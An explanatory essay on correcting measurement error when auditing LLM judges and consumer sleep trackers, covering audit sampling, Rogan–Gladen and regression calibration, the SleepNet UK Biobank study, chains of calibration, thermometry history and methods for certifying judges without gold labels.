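Suppose two judges review 1,000 clinical notes, of which 100 are flawed. Both judges flag 40 of the flawed notes, disagree on 20, and pass the other 40. They also disagree on 60 sound notes and both pass the remaining 840. An expert who reviews every note that either judge flagged finds 60 flawed ones and might conclude that 6% of the notes are flawed. If the expert also checks 200 of the 880 notes that both judges passed, about nine will be flawed. Scaling up to all 880 adds about 40 flawed notes, which brings the estimate to the correct 10%.

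Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend randomly reviewing cases the judge passed and cases where the judge and clinicians agree, because both may have made the same error. They also recommend hiding the judge's verdict from the reviewers. In a mammography study they cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. An expert who sees the verdict may repeat the judge's mistake, and the calibration sample will then make the judge look better than it is.

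A small audit can find no errors even when many exist. If an expert checks 100 randomly chosen passing notes and finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is still about 3%. At that rate, 1,500 of 50,000 passing notes would be flawed.

Auditors can give likely errors a higher chance of random selection, provided every case has a known chance above zero and the analysis weights each case accordingly. The gain over equal chances may be small. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the variance under an equal-chance audit was only 8% higher than under the best possible allocation.

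Unequal selection can also increase error. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's reported confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. When they took the same number from each group, the typical error was 4.6 points, because most of the answers were in one or two groups that got too few checks. When they sampled each group in proportion to its size, the error was 2.5 points. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling by confidence reduced the error about as much as adding a quarter more labels would, without using a judge. This works even if the reported confidence is inaccurate, as long as it separates better answers from worse ones.

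Auditors also have to decide when to stop. If they recompute an ordinary 95% interval after every case and stop as soon as the result looks decisive, they will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each, and the ordinary interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of them. A wider interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%.

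A well-designed comparison can sometimes replace expert labels. If a judge prefers long answers, those answers may be better or the judge may be biased. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that ordinary pairwise verdicts cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so a formula that "corrects for length" without further evidence relies on an untested assumption. A developer can test that assumption with a few trusted labels or with controlled pairs like Soumik's, which differ in length but are meant to have the same content.

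### Corrections in wearable research

The Rogan–Gladen formula works for sleep trackers too. The watch from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.46, records 88.4% sleep in people who sleep for 80% of the night. The correction gives (0.884 + 0.46 − 1) / 0.43 = 0.80. The watch recorded 91.6% for the patients, who slept just as long but lay still when awake. Correcting that figure with the healthy group's error rates gives 87% instead of 80%. Sharing a calibration sample between two language models is the same mistake.

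For continuous measurements, epidemiologists have long used *regression calibration*, especially in research on diet. They measure everyone with the cheap instrument and also measure a random subsample with the reference standard. In the subsample, they fit a line that predicts the true value from the cheap instrument's reading. They then replace everyone's reading with the predicted true value and run the main analysis on the predictions.

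Suppose people sleep for 400 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and the watch adds 20 minutes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 30. The fitted line is

predicted sleep = 64 + 0.8 × reading,

so a reading of 480 minutes becomes 448. In the earlier example, this noise made an hour of lost sleep appear to add 0.8 points of fatigue instead of 1. With the predicted values the slope is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the 20-minute bias is gone as well. A subsample of 100 people would estimate the 0.8 with a margin of about 0.08, so the corrected slope would still be uncertain by about 10%.

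The method assumes that among people who sleep the same amount, the watch's error is unrelated to fatigue. This assumption fails if tired people lie unusually still when awake. Guo and colleagues found that a device's errors can vary widely between wearers, so the method corrects relationships across a group but not one person's record.

Such corrections seem uncommon in research on consumer sleep trackers. Validation studies usually report a device's errors, but later researchers usually use its readings uncorrected. Chen and colleagues note that misclassification corrections have recently been used mainly in medicine, such as to estimate how common COVID-19 was from imperfect tests. Sleep-tracker researchers could apply these corrections by recording a random subsample of their own participants with polysomnography, since error rates from an older study of healthy volunteers would be a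 poor substitute.

### When the trusted labels are wrong too

All these methods treat the experts' labels as the truth. Suppose the experts accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. For a model that is right 95% of the time, they accept 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 91% of the answers. If the calibration sample comes from the same model, both PPI and Rogan–Gladen will estimate its accuracy at about 91%, and more labels will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the two kinds of expert error almost cancel, and the estimate is 69.5%. Expert error shrinks the estimated gap between the two models to about 21 points, when the true gap is 25.

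Expert error also distorts the judge's apparent quality. Suppose these experts calibrate the judge whose true J is 0.6, using the 70% model's answers. If the judge and experts make independent mistakes, J appears to be about 0.5. If they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because fluent wrong answers persuade both, J can appear higher than it is.

Choi and colleagues show that a statistician who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them with the same formula. For the 95% model, the calculation is (0.9075 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.95. Estimating those rates requires another set of cases with more certain answers, perhaps ones that several experts have settled together. Recovering the judge's own error rates also requires assuming that the judge and the experts err independently. Without the experts' error rates, one fallible label per answer is generally not enough to determine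 the model's accuracy, however many answers the experts label.

Two experts may also disagree without either being wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping the original ratings and reporting whether other defensible labels would change the conclusion. A simple way to do this is to repeat the correction with each expert's labels. If one clinician accepts 74% of the sampled notes as complete and another accepts 66%, the two PPI estimates will differ by about eight points, more than the margin of error of roughly ±5 points that either estimate would have with 200 labels.

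## Chains of comparison and the first instrument

Checking the experts against a more careful panel leaves the same problem, because the panel's error rate then has to be checked too. Most instruments are checked through a series of such comparisons. Each comparison can add error, and a sceptic can object that the series proves nothing because the first instrument had nothing to be compared with.

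### How error builds up along a chain

Suppose a nurse notes whether each patient is awake at 3 am, a clerk turns the notes into codes, and a program sorts the codes. The clerk works only from the notes, and the program works only from the codes. Youden's J is 0.8 for the nurse against the truth, 0.7 for the clerk against the nurse's notes, and 0.6 for the program against the clerk's codes.

Let s be the share of waking patients the nurse marks as awake, and f the share of sleeping patients she marks as awake, so s − f = 0.8. If the clerk enters "awake" for a share g of the notes that read "asleep", a J of 0.7 means the clerk enters it for g + 0.7 of the notes that read "awake". The clerk therefore codes g + 0.7s of the waking patients as awake and g + 0.7f of the sleeping ones. The difference is

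0.7 × (s − f) = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The same step for the program gives 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.336. If each link errs equally often in both directions, a chain of links that are right 90%, 85% and 80% of the time is right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The J values multiply only if each record in the chain depends on the truth solely through the record before it. A model trained on labels usually breaks this condition, because it takes the case itself as input. Suppose a technician is right on 90% of epochs and a sleep model matches 85% of the technician's labels. If the model matches right and wrong labels at the same rate, as in a pure chain, its true accuracy is 78%. If the model and the technician make their mistakes independently, its accuracy is about 94%, which is higher than that of its labels. Without either assumption, its accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

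### Traceability

Metrologists state the uncertainty of every link in a chain of comparisons. The international vocabulary quoted earlier, *VIM3*, calls a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference and each calibration's contribution to the uncertainty is included. Suppose the calibrations between a national standard and a laboratory balance have uncertainties of 1, 3 and 10 milligrams. If their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(1 + 9 + 100), or about 10.5 milligrams. The first two calibrations add only about 0.5 milligrams to the total because each has about a third of the uncertainty of the next.

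Thermometers once had no such chain. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's 2004 history of thermometry, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Nightly sleep scores from different brands of tracker have much the same problem today.

### From brain waves to 1,049 health outcomes

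*Accelerometer-derived real-world sleep stages and risk of incident diseases* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, September 2026) relies on a long chain of comparisons. It related sleep to 1,049 health outcomes in 95,559 UK Biobank participants. Each participant wore a wrist accelerometer for a week between 2013 and 2015, but their brain waves were not recorded. A neural network called SleepNet estimated their sleep stages from wrist movement.

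*Self-supervised learning of accelerometer data provides new insights for sleep* (Yuan, Plekhanova and colleagues, 2024) trained SleepNet on 1,113 nights that technicians had scored from polysomnography. The sleepers were members of an Australian family study and sleep patients in Newcastle. The table shows how SleepNet performed on nights left out of its training and on 53 nights from other groups in Leicester and Pennsylvania.

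| | Same groups as training (1,113 nights) | Other groups (53 nights) |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa for waking, REM and non-REM | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Average error in total sleep | +10 minutes | +48 minutes |
| Range covering about 95% of those errors | −101 to +120 minutes | −50 to +147 minutes |
| Average error in non-REM sleep | +34 minutes | +31 minutes |
| Average error in REM sleep | −24 minutes | −17 minutes as printed, apparently +17 |

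The last figure almost certainly has the wrong sign. Its published range, −56.7 to 91.0 minutes, is centered on +17, and the 48 minutes of extra sleep equal 31 minutes of non-REM plus 17 of REM. Luo and colleagues repeat the minus sign and list underestimated REM among their study's limitations. If the sign is wrong, SleepNet recorded too little REM in one set of people and too much in the other, so no single constant can correct the bias in both.

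The wrist measurement is the least reliable step in this chain. Technicians in the studies above agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.68 to 0.91, far above SleepNet's 0.32. SleepNet's main validation figures also combine light and deep sleep, although Luo and colleagues analyse the two separately.

### What SleepNet's errors could do to the findings

Luo and colleagues report 156 associations that passed a strict correction for multiple testing. A disease linked to two sleep measures counts twice, as type 2 diabetes does, so the associations cover fewer than 156 diseases. With six sleep measures and 1,049 outcomes, chance alone would produce about 0.3 associations at that threshold, so it explains almost none of the 156. The correction does not address measurement error.

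REM sleep accounted for 83 of the 156 associations and deep sleep for 7. SleepNet may measure deep sleep less accurately than REM sleep, and random error mostly weakens associations, so the difference does not show that REM sleep matters more for health.

A constant error would shift the measured hours but preserve the comparison between long and short sleepers. For 69 of the 86 outcomes with a curved relationship to sleep time, the lowest risk fell between 6 and 8 hours. If SleepNet added 48 minutes for these participants, as it did in Leicester and Pennsylvania, the true range would be about 5.2 to 7.2 hours. If the error was 10 minutes, as in the training groups, the range would hardly change. The study therefore gives weak grounds for recommending a particular number of hours.

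If SleepNet's errors are related to later diagnoses, they could create an association between estimated sleep and disease. Luo and colleagues expect the errors to be unrelated, but this is doubtful for Parkinson's disease and similar disorders, which affect movement. An extra 48 minutes of estimated REM sleep was associated with an 80% lower rate of parkinsonism, the largest reduction they highlight. According to *Transition dynamics modeling of pre-trained accelerometry representations for time to diagnosis*, REM sleep behavior disorder, in which people lose the normal paralysis of REM sleep and act out their dreams, can appear years before a Parkinson's diagnosis. A model that has learned to associate REM sleep with stillness could underestimate it in these people even if their brain waves showed the usual amount.

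Other work on the same recordings makes this more plausible. In *Detecting Parkinson’s Disease from Wrist-Worn Accelerometry in the U.K. Biobank*, Williamson, Telfer and colleagues (2021) detected diagnosed cases using periods of little movement as well as walking. *Real-world gait changes preceding Parkinson’s disease diagnosis* studied 314 participants who developed the disease after wearing the device. But REM sleep may also actually decline before diagnosis, and wrist data cannot separate the two explanations. When Luo and colleagues excluded diagnoses from the first two years, 95 of the 156 associations remained, but two years may be too short for a disorder that develops this slowly.

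Despite all these errors, we can still conclude that something in a week of wrist movement is related to later illness. That could be useful for prediction even if the "REM sleep" in the analysis is partly something else.

An earlier version of SleepNet shows which findings depend on the instrument. In a preprint with the same title, Yuan, Plekhanova and colleagues (2023) applied that version to almost the same UK Biobank participants.

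| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on the other groups' nights | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average REM sleep | 2.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| REM sleep in women and men | 2.4 and 2.7 hours | 1.6 and 1.4 hours |
| REM sleep in people with a history of insomnia symptoms | Less likely | More likely |
| Increase in death rate for short sleepers who slept efficiently | 42% | 29% |
| Increase in death rate for short sleepers who slept inefficiently | 69% | 36% |

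Between versions, measured REM sleep fell by an hour and two group comparisons reversed, while the reported kappa stayed the same. The versions disagree about whether women or men get more REM sleep, so at least one must be wrong. The link between short sleep and death weakened but kept its direction, so it deserves more confidence than any finding about sleep stages.

### The argument that nothing is ever verified

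The sceptic's argument has three steps:

1. The only way to verify an instrument is to compare it with another verified instrument.
2. The series of comparisons has to start with an instrument that nobody has verified.
3. Therefore no later instrument is verified either.

In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) raises the same problem for language models. If a second judge monitors the first, a third has to monitor the second, which leads to "infinite monitoring chains". He does not claim to avoid these chains. Like the disagreement checks described earlier, his method can prove that at least one judge is less accurate than required, but it raises no alarm when all the judges make the same mistake. It also treats an answer key as another judge, because the key could be wrong.

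*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) replies in part that evaluation gets simpler further along the chain. A model may write a long essay, but its judge only has to choose between two essays, so whoever checks the judge is checking a choice among two or three options. Such choices are easier to tally but no easier to get right, because deciding which of two proofs is valid can still require reading both.

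### How thermometers got started

Early makers of thermometers faced the sceptic's problem in practice. Temperature cannot be observed directly, so people infer it from something they can see, such as the height of a column of mercury. This requires a law connecting height to temperature, but to test that law they would already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law.

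According to NYU's notes, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that agreed at 0°C and 100°C could read 50°C, 44°C and 26°C at the same temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid to trust by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On an 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6 where he calculated 40, and alcohol read 33.7. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

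Henri Victor Regnault avoided the assumption in the 1840s by using a weaker test, *comparability*, which requires that thermometers of the same type at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5°C and another, made with different glass, read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C.

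A test for comparability can disqualify an instrument without any reference standard. The two versions of SleepNet fail this test on REM sleep, and so does the clinical-note judge whose verdicts depended on how strict its instruction was. Passing the test proves much less, because several types of thermometer might each be consistent and still disagree with one another. Regnault also never showed that air expands evenly with temperature.

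Regnault's apparatus is also a counterexample to the sceptic's first step. He used mercury thermometers, which he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes of his air thermometer. The tubes held so little air that an error in this temperature barely affected the result. An unverified instrument can therefore help to test another if its errors have little effect on the result.

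Chang accepts the sceptic's second step but denies that the starting point has to be verified. In what he calls *epistemic iteration*, people start with a fallible standard and use what they learn to correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that people first ordered things by how hot they felt. Thermometers that broadly matched those sensations then became precise enough to correct them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that this process never ends in a final proof, so experts have to judge when the agreement is good enough to build on.

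Sleep research has a similar history. Anyone can see that a person with closed eyes who does not answer is probably asleep. Brain wave recordings broadly matched such observations and then corrected them, for instance by showing that some people who lie still are awake.

Verifying an instrument, in the ordinary sense, only requires knowing its error rates, which people can know with more or less confidence. The sceptic is right that no instrument is verified if the word means proved beyond doubt. The thermometer case does not guarantee that every field will make the same progress. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures by how much pieces of clay shrank. Chang observes that the rival methods of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly founded as his, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

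### A detector that might not work

The sociologist Harry Collins based a version of the sceptical argument on a dispute in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, but other physicists built detectors and found none. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argued that physicists could not identify a good detector without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and could not know that without a good detector. He called this the *experimenters' regress* and concluded that social negotiation, not the experiments alone, had ended the dispute.

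Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that Weber's critics had good evidence against him. They had put pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, and they found no waves even when they analysed their data by Weber's method. Weber had also reported matching signals from two laboratories whose clocks, it turned out, were set to different time zones.

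Collins answered that an artificial pulse may not resemble a gravitational wave, so the calibration assumes part of what is in dispute. This is a real limitation, but artificial signals were only one of several kinds of evidence in Franklin's case.

Franklin and colleagues also considered whether someone could use a mercury thermometer to test if objects expand when heated, given that the thermometer itself relies on expansion. They answered that one can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on pressure.

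### Planted errors and impossible results

A researcher who puts an error into a text knows it is there without asking another judge. Such tests revealed the trouble, described earlier, that judges have with omissions and overstated claims. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted 120 defects in correct solutions. Half were one-digit slips, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. Four LLM judges labeled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors. They labeled none of the untouched steps as errors, so they would have looked perfect in a test with only correct solutions.

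The method has two weak points. Someone must establish that the original was correct, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for an essay. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the errors models make naturally, which is Collins's objection again.

An impossible result can also expose a fault without any trusted labels. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge appeared to mark none of a small model's 200 answers incorrect, although the researchers had already read some wrong ones. The program that extracted the verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also matches "INCORRECT". Similarly, Luo and colleagues' table of participants lists 57% as current smokers and 7% as never having smoked, but Yuan and colleagues report almost the reverse for the same cohort, so the row labels are probably swapped.

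Developers can deliberately plant an impossible case. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes 47 contract tests, one of which mistakenly required the system to report a full stop as a fatal legal violation. No honest system could pass that test, so a perfect score would show that something had gone wrong. In the same project, a data-processing error had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant, and the judge penalised a correct answer for contradicting those labels.

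### Which checks are available

The table compares what researchers can use for sleep and for the quality of an answer.

| Check | Sleep | Quality of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Two devices of the same model on one person | The same judge with reworded instructions or reordered answers |
| Known inputs | A volunteer who lies still but responds to every tone is awake; nobody can produce a chosen sleep stage on demand | Planted errors and problems with provable answers |
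| Predicting something measured another way | Reaction times the next day, or later illness | Whether a program runs, a forecast comes true or a patient recovers |
| Instruments built on different principles | Brain waves, movement and responses to sound | Tests and proof checkers for some questions, but mostly human and model judgment for others |

Successful prediction shows that a reading contains information, but not what the information is about, as the Parkinson's example illustrates. Agreement between instruments built on different principles is stronger evidence, and sleep researchers can get it when telling sleep from waking. For essays or emotional support, there may be no instrument that works on a different principle from a reader's opinion.

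Those qualities may not be single quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects to fit on one scale without losing meaning. The same is arguably true of "quality". *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes psychology's slow progress partly to neglect of the problem that thermometer makers faced.

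### Certifying judges without gold labels

Two 2026 papers tried to test whether a judge is trustworthy using little or no human grading. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) corrupted a judge's inputs by increasing amounts and checked whether its accuracy fell. A judge whose accuracy stays the same is probably not using the information it was given. GPT-5-mini passed on all four text datasets but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks with tables of numbers.

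Failing this test is a useful warning, although a judge's accuracy cannot drop if it was already guessing. Passing shows only that the judge responds to its input, which a biased judge could also do. Measuring accuracy also required each dataset's correct labels, so the test still needs a reference standard.

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support. They consider human ratings in this area too inconsistent to serve as a standard, so they proposed three "certificates" instead: the judges must agree with one another, the findings must recur with other judges, and the scores must reproduce a known ordering of models by capability.

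The first two certificates use the same five judges, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so an error common to all five would affect both and go undetected. The third is in tension with their main finding, that some emotional support skills do not improve with general capability. If that finding is right, matching the order of capability is doubtful evidence of accuracy.

Their better evidence comes from testing the scores on models built to behave in known ways. They made 16 predictions about how the scores should rank these models, and 13 were correct. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, guessing would get at least 13 right about one time in a hundred. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem also raised its score for holding back advice by about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale.

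These results suggest that the judges can detect large, deliberate differences in behavior, but they do not show that people seeking support would prefer the higher-scoring replies. On real conversations, the judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40, or 0.15 by a measure that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues say their certificates do not replace a trial in which people use the same scoring rules.
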